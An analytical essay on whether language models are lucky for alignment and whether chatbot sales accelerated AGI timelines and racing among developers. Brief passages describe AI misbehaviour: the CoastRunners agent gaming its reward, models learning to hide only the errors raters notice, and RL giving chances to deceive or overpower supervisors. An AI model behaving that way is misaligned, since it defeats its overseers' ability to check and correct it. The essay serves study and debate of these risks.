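# The commercial success of chatbots and its effect on AI timelines, competition and alignment

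## Why language models are called lucky for alignment, and how they became products

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one short piece at a time, how a passage will continue. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. People and companies paid for chatbots well before the chatbots could do most of the work that people do.

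Alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, because mistaken aims in such a capable system could be hard or impossible to correct. Many alignment researchers consider it lucky that progress towards AGI has come through language models, which learn from human writing, rather than through the kind of system they expected in the late 2010s. Others reply that the usefulness of these models attracted money and competitors, which left less time and care for safety work. Both sides may be right, and it remains unclear whether the models' usefulness has harmed safety as much as their other properties have helped it.

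### The path that researchers expected

From roughly 2016 to 2019, reinforcement learning (RL) was a leading candidate for the route to AGI. RL trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions instead of giving it examples to copy. Kirgis (2025), in *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment*, illustrates the difference with chess. A program trained on positions labelled as won or lost learns only to judge positions, but a player has to choose moves. An RL program plays, receives a reward when it wins, and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that led to the win. It is trained to maximise the discounted sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Training therefore favours long plans, including plans that give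 something up now for more later.

Games suited the method because they produce a score automatically. Laboratories worked through Atari games, Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and it seemed natural to expect that they would move on to ever wider collections of games and simulated worlds until general ability appeared. People were seriously asking whether deep RL (RL with large neural networks) could lead to AGI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, for example, asked Jan Leike this in a podcast interview when he was a safety researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind.

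The alignment prospects on this path looked poor. An agent trained to maximize scores might plan very well yet know nothing about language or what people care about, and its designers would have had to state what they wanted as a formula. Such a formula can reward behavior very different from what its designers intended. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it with the game's points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing and catching fire, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

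### From text prediction to a helpful assistant

Language models came from a different method. Developers first train a neural network on an enormous body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. At each point in a text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every "token", which may be a word or a fragment of one). Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next word. This value is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

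This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If someone types "Why is the sea salty?", the model may well continue with "Why is the sky blue?", because questions like these appear together in quiz lists on many web pages. That is a reasonable prediction of the text, but it is useless to someone who wants an answer.

Instruction tuning fixes part of this problem. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to predict those answers, so it still imitates, but it imitates a helpful respondent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further by using comparisons. Suppose the model produces two answers to the question of why the sea is salty. Answer A explains that rivers carry dissolved salts from rock to the sea, where water evaporates and the salt stays behind. Answer B says the salt comes from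 fish. A rater prefers A. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the predicted probability of a rater preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores 2 and B scores 0, about 88% of raters would be expected to choose A. Developers then use RL to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. They usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and hard optimisation would exploit its errors.

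The term "imitation paradigm" covers both training a network to predict human-written text and then adjusting its behaviour. RL plays only a small part, and it starts from a network that already handles language.

Leike, by then head of alignment at OpenAI, explained a known limit of RLHF in a 2023 podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The method assumes that raters can tell good answers from bad ones, which they can't do once the work is too complex for them to check. Raters can only penalise errors they notice, so a model might learn to avoid only the mistakes that humans would find.

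### The claim of luck

Leike had published an early and full statement of the claim that language models are lucky for alignment on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. The blog post was titled *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, and Longterm Wiki keeps a copy as *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. Its first argument is headed "The AI tech tree is looking favorably", after the branching order in which players unlock technologies in strategy games. Leike wrote that a few years earlier, the path to AGI had seemed to lead through RL agents that learned from scratch in games. Those agents would have pursued simple scores such as survival or victory, known little about human values, and taken a lot of effort to align.

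He explained the contrast in an interview for a podcast on AI risk research, AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Language models "come preloaded with a lot of knowledge about what humans care about", and developers can talk to them. RLHF had also worked better than he expected. When he and his colleagues first tried it on game-playing agents, he thought it might fail, because it trained one network on the output of another and added deep RL, which was already hard to get working on its own. The resulting agents came close to matching those trained on the real game score. OpenAI later applied RLHF to GPT-3, its large model of 2020, and called the result InstructGPT. On tasks that paying customers had submitted, people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a base model a hundred times its size.

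Leike put the chance that some version of his team's plan would align superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at 85%, up from about 60% a year before. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned a play-money prediction market that stood at 15%, though on the harder question of success within four years. Leike's estimate depended partly on the nature of language models, but also on his plan to align a system of roughly human level and have it do the remaining alignment research, which relied on checking such research being easier than producing it. He also worked for the company that sold the models. His estimate shows how much one well-informed insider's view had changed, but it does not measure safety.

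In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, noted that the most capable models had been trained with a great deal of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning (RL). He thought this was good for alignment because pretraining gives a model many human-like concepts, and limited RL gives it few opportunities to score better by deceiving or overpowering its supervisors. He also guessed that RL's share of training would grow, which he considered worse for alignment.

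Four years after Leike's post, the pseudonymous 307th (2026) made the same claim in a LessWrong post, *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*: "We got lucky in a lot of ...". The post gives the most compact list of the supposed advantages, which vary considerably in strength and each depend on a different mechanism.

### How each advantage is supposed to work

307th argues that language models learn human knowledge and values long before they are capable enough to take control from people. To predict what a character says after a friend breaks a promise, a network does better if it represents promises, disappointment and blame. Nobody has to teach these concepts separately, and later tuning only has to select among concepts the model already has, which would explain why a modest amount of human feedback changed InstructGPT so much. Filan doubted that the text contains what alignment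 needs, because he could not himself write down how a superintelligent system should behave, and so his writings could not contain the answer. Leike replied that the model doesn't need a compact rule, only the ability to predict what Filan would say about a given situation, and that this seems well within reach. He conceded the more serious point that a system might know exactly what people want and still decline to do it, like a very competent sociopath.

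A related reason is how developers set the goal. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* explains that in the RL systems that worried earlier researchers, the reward function is program code, and the agent maximises it ruthlessly, including in ways the programmer never intended. The LessWrong post *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that almost all discussion of AI risk before about 2022 assumed that nobody could convey human values or intentions to a computer, and that the field has not revised its arguments since. With a language model, developers make certain outputs more probable and trust the network to learn the general pattern. 307th calls this pointing at the goal instead of defining it, and defends the trust by arguing that deep learning would not work if networks generalised badly. That is a fair argument about typical cases, but safety depends a good deal on unusual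 ones. The survey paper *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) states that no reliable technique for steering such models then existed and that they need not express the values of their creators.

Leike added an advantage that 307th leaves out. Predicting the next word is a short-sighted objective, so pretraining does not by itself force a model to pursue long-term goals. Filan objected that the people who write texts have such goals. A scientist writes a paper to advance a project or a career, and a model that predicts the paper well might learn to pursue similar goals. Leike answered that training finds simple mechanisms first, such as one that looks for the last place where the current word occurred and copies what followed it. Modelling an agent with long-term goals, its plans and the world's response to them is far more complicated, and a network has a limited number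 of layers in which to do it for each word. He expected this ability to develop late, but said that researchers should measure this rather than assume it. The argument covers only pretraining, and developers have since added much more RL. *Foom & Doom 2*, another essay on the difficulty of alignment, attributes the helpful and honest behaviour of today's models to imitation and predicts that this behaviour will not last if developers replace imitation with another method.

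Another advantage is that language models work in words, so people can read what they write, including the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer. A Go program offers nothing comparable. 307th's post proposes asking a model in the middle of training whether the process is giving it bad drives, before they would have taken root. An honest answer would be valuable, but the training under suspicion would also have shaped the answer. A commenter objected that neural networks are unusually opaque and that older AI, which ran on hand-written rules, would have been much easier to analyse. Both the post and the commenter are right about this, since people can read a model's words but mostly not the computation behind them. In early 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that reading outputs supported many of the methods then in use at Anthropic,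 where he now works, and that this was alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

The least obvious reason to call language models lucky is that they depend on computing power. 307th argues that if the best AI had depended mainly on a clever algorithm, anybody with the right idea could have joined in, timelines would have been much harder to predict, and every developer would have needed all its staff on capabilities to keep up. Because training takes vast numbers of chips, few companies can compete at the front, and those few can spare people for alignment. Another commenter doubted the premise, since a good "harness", the software that gives a model tools and memory, can improve its performance without a new training run. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* lists as its first point that models become predictably more capable as investment grows,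 even without targeted innovation. This is a bigger problem for 307th's argument, because high costs slow development only while money is short, and a product that sells well brings in money.

The last reason is gradual progress. 307th thinks language models are less likely than hand-written systems to "FOOM", the field's slang for sudden, runaway self-improvement. If ability grows in steps, researchers can study a weaker system before they face a stronger one. Leike found this reassuring too in 2026, when he thought the transition to an automated alignment researcher looked like a series of small improvements, so safeguards could develop alongside it. Particular skills can still jump suddenly when average ability grows smoothly, and the 2023 survey lists the unpredictable emergence of important behaviours among its eight points. Gradual progress also means that there are years in which a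 model is far from AGI but useful enough for a company to sell.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Language models' advantages for alignment overlap with their commercial appeal. Customers pay for a system that understands plain requests and does what they meant, which is also much of what alignment researchers hoped to get from RLHF.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and in June opened it to outside developers through an API, an interface that lets other companies' programs send text to the model and receive its continuation. GPT-3 was a base model, so developers had to write their prompts carefully, for instance by putting a few answered questions before the one they wanted answered. In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, previewed Copilot, which used an OpenAI model to complete programmers' code, and it began charging for Copilot a year later. InstructGPT became the default in OpenAI's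 API in January 2022. By then alignment work and product work had partly merged. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* names training with human feedback as the first pillar of its alignment programme. Leike took InstructGPT's comparison with a model a hundred times larger as good news about alignment, and it was equally good news commercially. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that revenue will always be at least a complementary objective in OpenAI's technical decisions, however sincere its staff are.

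On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free web page. Its underlying model had finished training early that year, and similar models were already available through the API. ChatGPT was new mainly because it was trained for conversation and anybody could try it without writing a program. Soon after the launch, Rob Wiblin said in his introduction to another 80,000 Hours interview that AI was all over the news again. He described a system that wrote poems, television scripts and working code, not yet as well as a person but getting close in many situations.

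### What the success may have changed

A reply to 307th's post accepts most of its claims about luck but says that the field has been "equally unlucky" in the circumstances of the push for AGI. It cites both a breakneck pace and a preference for capabilities over alignment in the same sentence. People on both sides of the dispute tend to combine complaints this way, which makes three different claims hard to tell apart.

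Someone who expected AGI in 2050 may try ChatGPT and change their forecast to 2035. They have learned something about how far the technology had come, but the date when AGI will arrive may not have changed. The new forecast may even help if it leads people to prepare sooner.

Another claim is that ChatGPT's launch brought AGI closer. Testing this means estimating how much sooner AGI arrives than it would have if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, a quantity known as counterfactual acceleration. It depends on how much extra money and effort the launch attracted and on how soon a rival would have released something similar. Acceleration harms safety because some safety research has to happen in sequence. If one experiment must finish before researchers can design the next, hiring more people does not make up for the lost months.

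The remaining claim is about how developers behave. In this debate, a race means that each developer takes less care because it fears falling behind. Two companies might each cut a month of testing for fear of the other without changing when AGI arrives. Investment might also bring AGI forward by two years while every developer tests as thoroughly as before. Earlier AGI and less careful testing can reinforce each other, since a company that believes AGI is near has more reason to hurry. But evidence for one, such as a survey of forecasters on timelines or a record of shortened testing, cannot establish the other.

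## The case that commercial success cost more than it gave

Someone can accept every advantage on 307th's list and still think the disadvantages outweigh them. The commenter who called the field "equally unlucky" under *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* takes roughly this view, arguing that "even if alignment is dead easy", developers in a hurry are prone to get it wrong.

The fuller argument is that a useful product brings in money and skilled people, and most of both go into making models more capable, so AGI arrives sooner. Alignment researchers then have less time, which matters most for work that extra staff cannot speed up. The profits also attract more large companies, which makes restraint harder to agree on and regulation harder to pass. If every step holds, a technology that is easy to align and sells well could be more dangerous than one that is harder to align and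 that nobody wants to buy. Some steps have good evidence behind them, but others rest on little more than judgement.

Another commenter doubted that the luck had been so bad. They supposed that a typical LessWrong reader of earlier years would have been pleased to hear that the two major AI laboratories would both know about the alignment problem and try to reduce it. Profit motives had perhaps turned out stronger than people imagined, they argued, but only because AI was progressing slowly enough for companies to sell the intermediate versions, and slow progress is good for safety. The commenter is right about where the profits came from, since nobody would have had time to build a chatbot business if AI had gone from useless to AGI within a few months. But progress that starts slowly can speed up once sales come in, so the objection doesn't settle how much revenue changes the pace.

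307th, in *307th's Shortform*, also conceded some bad luck: neural networks are hard to understand, superintelligence is relatively easy to train, and many people find AI risk inherently implausible, including some who are fixated on building AGI. This list does not include commercial success. If superintelligence is easy to train, it would come fairly soon whether or not chatbots sold well, and their success would be less to blame.

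### Where the money and people go

Fortune (2023) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the company thought ChatGPT would be "a medium deal". Instead, it gained 100 million users within two months and prompted a string of competitors to launch their own models. The first step of the argument, that commercial success drew in competitors, is therefore well supported, at least for the months after the launch.

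How the new resources split between capability and safety is harder to establish. The forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that the safety field looks crowded and well funded from a distance, but that far fewer people work on alignment than it seems and their research is not on track. The post describes how small the field was, but it doesn't show what share of the new funding went to safety, since a small field can grow quickly.

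Companies recover what they spend on capability through sales, but they recover spending on alignment mainly where the work also improves the product, as InstructGPT did. Theoretical work on systems that do not yet exist earns nothing in the meantime. Companies are therefore likely to favour capability over alignment and, within alignment, work that makes current models more pleasant to use. This is an inference from incentives, and confirming it would require data on company budgets and staff numbers.

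### Two toy worlds

Even if most of the money goes to capability, it may not bring AGI much closer. A debate from May 2023 is useful for thinking about this. Andrew Critch, who had by then spent about twelve years working to reduce threats to humanity's survival, wrote in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that OpenAI had on balance made the world safer. He argued that its products, which were helpful but visibly fallible, gave people a concrete way to discuss AI. A commenter disagreed in a long reply and set out two deliberately oversimplified models of progress.

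In the computing-limited world, the price of computing alone determines when AGI arrives. OpenAI can't change how fast that price falls, so its early products don't bring AGI any closer. Meanwhile, researchers can study real networks such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, and everyone else can see what is coming. The commenter considers OpenAI's capability work strictly good in this world because it spreads the same progress over more visible stages.

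In the idea-limited world, the price of computing is irrelevant. Reaching AGI takes a series of discoveries, which people make roughly in order. The commenter's examples include the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), RLHF, and the jump in scale from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Whoever completes one step early moves all the later ones forward, and a striking result also persuades others to work on the next step. On this view, OpenAI deserves no credit for warning the public, because its own work brought AGI closer. Somebody would have built such a model eventually, and the public would have been warned then.

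The commenter says that both models are false, since developers can make up for weak algorithms with more computing power and vice versa, but thinks the second is closer to reality. On this view, progress comes mostly from new insights and from trying out "old, but expensive, ideas". Few organisations could have bet on scaling up GPT-2 or on RLHF, and fewer still would have done so soon. Once something like ChatGPT existed, building larger models became an obvious thing to try. The commenter guesses that OpenAI brought such a system forward by 3 to 7 years, and describes this estimate as eyeballing. The commenter thinks OpenAI is better than most companies that might have taken its place, but not by enough to make up for the lost years.

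This argument is about OpenAI's research choices and only indirectly about commercial success. The commenter remarks that nearly any company with such a technology would have sold it. If so, the decision to sell was hardly a separate cause, and most of the lost time would be due to OpenAI's earlier bet on large language models, which it made before it had much to sell.

There is little evidence about which world is closer to ours. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper that models what happens after AI takes over AI research, assumes that half of recent progress came from more computing and half from better software, including algorithms, data and fine-tuning. That split would put our world midway between the two. But it is an input to the paper's model, and the paper acknowledges that guesswork significantly influences its results.

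The two causes may also be hard to separate. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, distinguishes algorithms that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of computing power. Multi-query attention, a technique from 2019, reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major constraint, and its benefits were not immediately apparent. It became important as models grew. An idea can therefore get little attention until somebody pays for a model large enough to need it. This fits the commenter's remark about expensive ideas and is one way revenue could speed up discovery.

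Revenue matters even in the computing-limited world, where the comment treats early products as harmless, because a company's budget determines when it can afford a training run. Suppose that AGI takes a training run costing $100 billion at today's prices, and that prices halve every two years. A company with $1 billion to spend must wait about 13 years for prices to fall a hundredfold. With $10 billion, it waits less than 7. A product that raises budgets tenfold therefore brings AGI forward by more than six years without any new ideas. The effect would be smaller if the extra demand raised chip prices, but early products are harmless in this world only if they leave spending unchanged. In judging commercial success, which toy world is closer to reality therefore matters less than how much sales added to budgets.

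### Research that more people cannot speed up

An earlier AGI harms alignment only if researchers cannot do the same work in less time. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, explained why they might not manage this. He was responding to people who defended their capability research by saying that it advanced alignment more than it advanced capabilities.

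Soares imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on side by side, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The remaining 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, an event that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if it pays for all 900 years of parallel work. Soares calls the scarce resource serial time, meaning calendar time for steps that have to follow one another.

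Soares thinks the study of a trained model's internal workings is relatively easy to do in parallel, because many researchers could examine the same model at once. Theory has to proceed more in sequence. In his reading of the history of science, fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and replacing them takes a new generation trained well enough to see the problem and young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people work on it.

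The capability researcher in Soares's imagined dialogue replies, reasonably, that as AGI gets close, the best minds will turn to alignment and money will follow them, so the last few years will contain an enormous amount of research. Soares answers that this adds researcher-years but no calendar time. He also doubts that this final period would be long, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, laboratories publish or leak their insights, and excited people persuade themselves that it is fine to continue.

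The structure of this argument is convincing, but its numbers are invented. Soares chose 25 years as an illustration and said his real model was more complicated. Some research, such as his example of general relativity, has needed years of solitary thought, but alignment may not resemble it. RLHF came out of experiments on trained networks, and such experiments take months. Some participants in the 2023 debate also believed that most alignment theory from before language models was a dead end. If they were right, the relevant years are the preparation time, which starts when useful work becomes possible.

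Some capability research must also be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard models of automated AI research for assuming that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many there already are. A training run takes time, and its results may determine what the next one should test. A thousand teams working in parallel may also make the same few discoveries. The article is about very large numbers of automated researchers, but similar limits apply to people a company hires with its chatbot revenue.

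How much alignment research is lost to a shorter timeline depends on how much the field grows and whether extra staff can speed up the work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the speed of research rises with the number of researchers to the power 0.4. Ten times as many capability researchers then work about 2.5 times as fast, and a ten-year path to AGI shrinks to four years. If alignment staff also grow tenfold, they get as much done in those four years as they would have in ten. If they only double, they do a little over five years' worth. On work like Soares's 25-year pieces, where extra staff make no difference, they do only four years' worth.

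Faster progress therefore does not by itself put alignment behind. It does so if the money goes disproportionately to capability, or if more of alignment research than of capability research has to be done in sequence. These two claims need evidence more than any others in the argument. Soares supports the second with a plausible reading of history, but nobody in this debate has measured it.

### More companies at the front

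Investors who have watched a chatbot gain 100 million users are more willing to pay another company's entry costs, which makes it less likely that the cost of computing will keep serious developers few, as 307th hopes. Some of the apparent newcomers, however, were already serious developers. Google had trained PaLM, one of the strongest language models of its time, before ChatGPT came out, but had not released it as a product. ChatGPT affected what Google did with such models more than how many companies could build them.

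Voluntary restraint becomes more fragile as the number of developers grows. If each developer had an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement to hold back, the chance that all of them kept it would be 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. Real companies' choices are not independent, because companies watch one another, and one defection could lead all the rest to abandon the agreement. A law that applied to every developer could make their number nearly irrelevant.

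Such a law may be harder to pass once many companies have customers and revenue to protect. But the same products gave voters and legislators a reason to want one. Critch thought that OpenAI's testimony to Congress had helped people come to grips with the risk, and he had signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. The chain's claim about regulation is among its weakest because it leaves out the support for regulation that commercial success also creates.

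Critch's own estimates of the danger nevertheless give the argument from numbers some support. Although he welcomed OpenAI's releases, he put the probability of extinction from a single AI system out of control at 15–25%, and from interactions among many AGI systems at about 50%, even if each system obeyed its creators and users. These estimates don't measure the harm done by each extra company, because one company can run many systems. He also wanted regulators to stop Microsoft from training large models because he considered its deployments reckless. A commenter pointed out that Microsoft could act as it did because OpenAI had partnered with it, and that this was fairly predictable.

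Altman has expressed a similar concern about other developers. *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) collects his public statements, including a remark to ABC News that OpenAI would not be the only creator of this technology and that others would not adopt some of its safety limits. In June 2023 he said that he lost most sleep over the hypothetical idea that "we already have done something really bad by launching ChatGPT". He added that there might have been "something hard and complicated in there" that OpenAI did not understand and had already set in motion. This is vague, but it sounds more like a fear about the system than about rivals or timelines, so it supports the case less than it may seem to. Fortune (2025) reported that he was by then losing sleep over small decisions about how a model behaves, because they reach hundreds of millions of people,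 and that he gave suicidal users as an example. He did not say on either occasion that the launch had started a race.

### What would have happened anyway

Critch credits OpenAI's releases with making the public take AI seriously. One participant in the discussion relayed a counterargument from a private conversation, that good effects which follow a release might have happened without it. Without GPT-4, the argument goes, some later system would have frightened people. If AI had meanwhile progressed more slowly because companies felt less pressure, people would have been frightened at least as long before AGI.

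If AGI arrives in 2035, a chatbot release in 2022 gives the public 13 years' warning. If delaying the release by two years also delays AGI by two years, because investment starts later, the public still has 13 years' warning and researchers gain two years before the release. But if falling computing prices mean that AGI arrives in 2035 regardless, the same delay cuts the warning to 11 years and gives researchers no extra time.

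The benefit to safety research fails the test more plainly. Researchers could already use models similar to ChatGPT through OpenAI's API, and one commenter noted that they were doing good work with those models before the launch. ChatGPT added much less to their experiments than to public excitement and investment. Public alarm is a less certain case. The participant who passed on the counterargument accepted its logic but suspected that the quick succession of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 had startled people in a way that slower releases might not have.

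The costs, like the benefits, count only if they would not have happened without the launch of ChatGPT. Another commenter thought that hype and funding were inevitable once AI reached a certain level, and that it was better for them to come early, while there was more time to rein the technology in. If a rival would have released a comparable chatbot within months, the launch accelerated AI by a few months at most, and the race would have come anyway. The public alarm and the investment boom followed from the same products, so critics who call the alarm inevitable and the boom avoidable would have to show that the public would have become worried without ChatGPT and that investors needed to see it succeed before they acted.

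## The case that early usefulness was part of the luck

Critics of the chatbot boom tend to treat sales as a drawback of an otherwise lucky technology. Other people who worry about the same dangers think its early usefulness was also lucky. Some of them, like Critch, point to public awareness. They also make arguments about research time, unused computing power, customers' preferences and what can be learned from profits about the pace of progress, and each of these has a different difficulty.

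### An earlier start for useful research

The commenter who guessed that OpenAI had brought language models forward by 3 to 7 years counted those years as time lost for alignment research. Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI risk for many years, replied in the same 2023 discussion that the loss was probably small, because he suspected that most alignment research from before language models was a dead end.

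Sotala gave several reasons. Older writing often assumed that an AGI would have to be an agent with its own goals, and that its mind would work more like a computer program than like a person's. A base model fits neither assumption well, because it can continue a text in the voice of almost any character without sharing that character's aims. He also mentioned the Outcome Pump, an old thought experiment that shows how hard it is to state a wish completely. A man asks a machine that brings about whatever result its user specifies to get his mother far from a burning building. An explosion throws her body clear, because he forgot to specify that she should be alive. Sotala thinks a pump driven by something like a language model would probably get the task right. Language models had also given researchers something like experimental data on a forerunner of AGI, where before they had only theory.

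Another participant restated the argument, and Sotala accepted the paraphrase as exactly correct. It holds that only preparation time matters, whereas people usually treat the whole period before AGI as a resource that a reckless company can use up. Language models may have brought AGI closer, but they also made useful research possible sooner. Without them, it might have become possible only just before AGI, or never. In that case, the preparation time gained would be worth far more than the time lost at the end.

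OpenAI's bet gave researchers more time to prepare only if it brought useful research forward by more years than it brought AGI forward. Suppose that useful research began with GPT-3 in 2020 and AGI arrives in 2035, which gives researchers 15 years. Suppose also that without the bet, a similar model would have appeared in 2025. If AGI would then have come in 2037, researchers would have had 12 years, so the bet gave them three more. If AGI would have come in 2043, they would have had 18, so the bet left them with three fewer.

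The participant who wrote the paraphrase saw this difficulty and asked whether language models had to come before AGI. AGI might have arrived without them, or they might always come first, either by about the same number of years or by a varying interval that OpenAI lengthened or shortened. The participant's guess was closest to a fixed interval, because language models are impressive and practical enough to drive the development of AGI.

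That guess is the best objection to Sotala's argument, and it rests on commercial success. If useful chatbots attract the money that pays for the remaining work on AGI, then AGI follows them after roughly the same delay whenever they appear, and getting them earlier adds no time to prepare. Sotala could still say that little was lost, since he thinks the years before chatbots were nearly useless for technical research. Those years were more useful for work that doesn't require a language model to study, such as training researchers or building institutions that could regulate AI.

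Useful research also may not have had to wait for language models. One safety researcher argued in 2023 that there had been plenty to study five years before, since nobody yet understood how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, or AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, worked internally. If this is right, researchers could already have been preparing when OpenAI made its bet, and bringing AGI closer only reduced the time they had. Sotala's side can answer that an image classifier reveals little about how a system represents human wishes. But some methods for examining networks may carry over from one kind to another, so useful research probably began less suddenly than the paraphrase suggests.

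The argument is weaker for ChatGPT itself, since researchers already had GPT-3 to study and any acceleration shortened a preparation period that had already begun. However, the prospect of profit may have helped pay for the models on which useful research began, even though most of the sales came later. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's statement of strategy, Sam Altman recalled that the company had not expected scale to matter so much. When it realised that scale would be critical, it concluded that it could not raise enough money as a non-profit and adopted a new structure.

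### Using up the overhang early

An overhang is unused computing power or model ability that somebody could later exploit suddenly. Early spending can use up this overhang while AI is still weak, which leaves less room for a jump in ability when AI is strong.

Suppose that chip prices halve every two years and that no one will ever spend more than $100 billion on a training run. If the largest budget stays at $100 million until 2032 and then rises to the limit within two years, the computing power behind the largest model grows 2,000-fold, because the budget grows 1,000-fold and each dollar buys twice as much. If budgets had reached the limit earlier, computing power would only double in those two years. Early spending means that AI reaches any given level sooner but progresses more slowly from there.

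The size of this effect depends on how far useful AI is from AGI. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the distance in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Its best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. That is a little over 13 doublings. If budgets had stopped growing and better chips and algorithms supplied one doubling a year, getting from the 20% level to AGI would take about 13 years. A sudden thousandfold increase in budgets would supply ten of the doublings and cut the time to between three and four years. The rate of one doubling a year is only illustrative, but it shows why someone might prefer the spending to happen before AI reaches the 20% level.

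Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, made a version of this argument in 2023. He was defending the publication of what language models can and can't do, which some people opposed because it might attract investment. His main example was language model agents, programs that use a model to break a task into steps and carry them out. Companies were spending billions on larger models. He argued that if they spent only millions on agents, neglected improvements would pile up like "dry tinder", and a small investment could later make AI much more capable all at once.

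He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day is about twice as valuable for technical safety work when AI is very powerful, since researchers can then study systems close to the dangerous ones. On these guesses, the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now. He thought later time was even more valuable for policy, because governments respond mainly to what AI can already do.

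OpenAI's strategy rested on similar reasoning. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, though many people now also use the word for the last years before AGI. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly because the compute overhang would be smaller and partly because coordination seemed easier. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, written by two people outside the company who don't fully accept the view, explains the reasoning. They concede that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be safer still, but they think a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, while a handful of Western companies lead the field and most of them acknowledge the danger. A ban on large training runs could make things worse, because chips would keep improving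 while developers waited.

A commenter under their post estimated how much time such a pause would lose later. If better algorithms and better chips contribute about equally to progress, a six-month pause in AI research would stop only half of that progress. Developers would catch up faster afterwards, so the world would gain six months at today's level of AI and lose about three months at a more advanced level. This matches Christiano's estimate of half a day lost for each day gained, though both estimates are guesses.

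Readers of *Planning for AGI and beyond* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what Altman meant by an overhang. If it means how much more developers could still spend on computing, an early AGI comes with a large overhang, because they have not yet reached the limit. If it means the computing power left over once someone has built AGI, an early AGI leaves less, because it needs almost everything available. One reader pointed out that after a ten-year halt in research, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Altman's claim makes sense on the second meaning. But the claim compares steady research with stopping and restarting, and few people who regret the chatbot boom wanted research to stop for ten years.

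Another commenter on the case for short timelines objected that a company cannot simply choose a slow takeoff. It can shorten timelines by spending more, but the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology. A company that shortens timelines in the hope of a slower takeoff therefore gives up time that everyone would certainly have had, in exchange for later time that may never come.

The exchange fails if early revenue pays for computing power that would not otherwise exist. Christiano described how early purchases might slow later progress. If laboratories bought every available chip in 2023, they could train bigger models the next year, but the next increase would have to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. Chatbot revenue, however, can pay for those factories. They take years to build, so the extra chips would arrive later, when Christiano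 thinks time is most valuable.

He allowed for this in a footnote. Speeding up every part of AI by one day brings AGI one day closer, so the time given back must average zero across all kinds of progress. He thought it was probably above zero for software and well below zero for more or better chips. What the money is spent on therefore matters as much as when it is spent. If the figure for chips were minus a half, a day's acceleration now would lose another half-day later, and with later time counting double, the total loss would equal two days now.

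By early 2024 Altman was raising money to expand AI chip production. A LessWrong reader asked why anyone worried about a compute overhang would do that, and suspected that the published reasoning rationalised what Altman already wanted to do. Another reader noted that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4's release to reduce acceleration, which doesn't fit a preference for short timelines either.

The strategy also requires developers to slow down later, when the extra time is supposed to be valuable. OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example because deployment was accelerating an unsafe race. Scott Alexander's essay *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares this to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The analogy is a little unfair, since early chatbots did less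 direct harm than burning oil does, but OpenAI's promise has the same weakness, because the company itself decides when the condition has been met.

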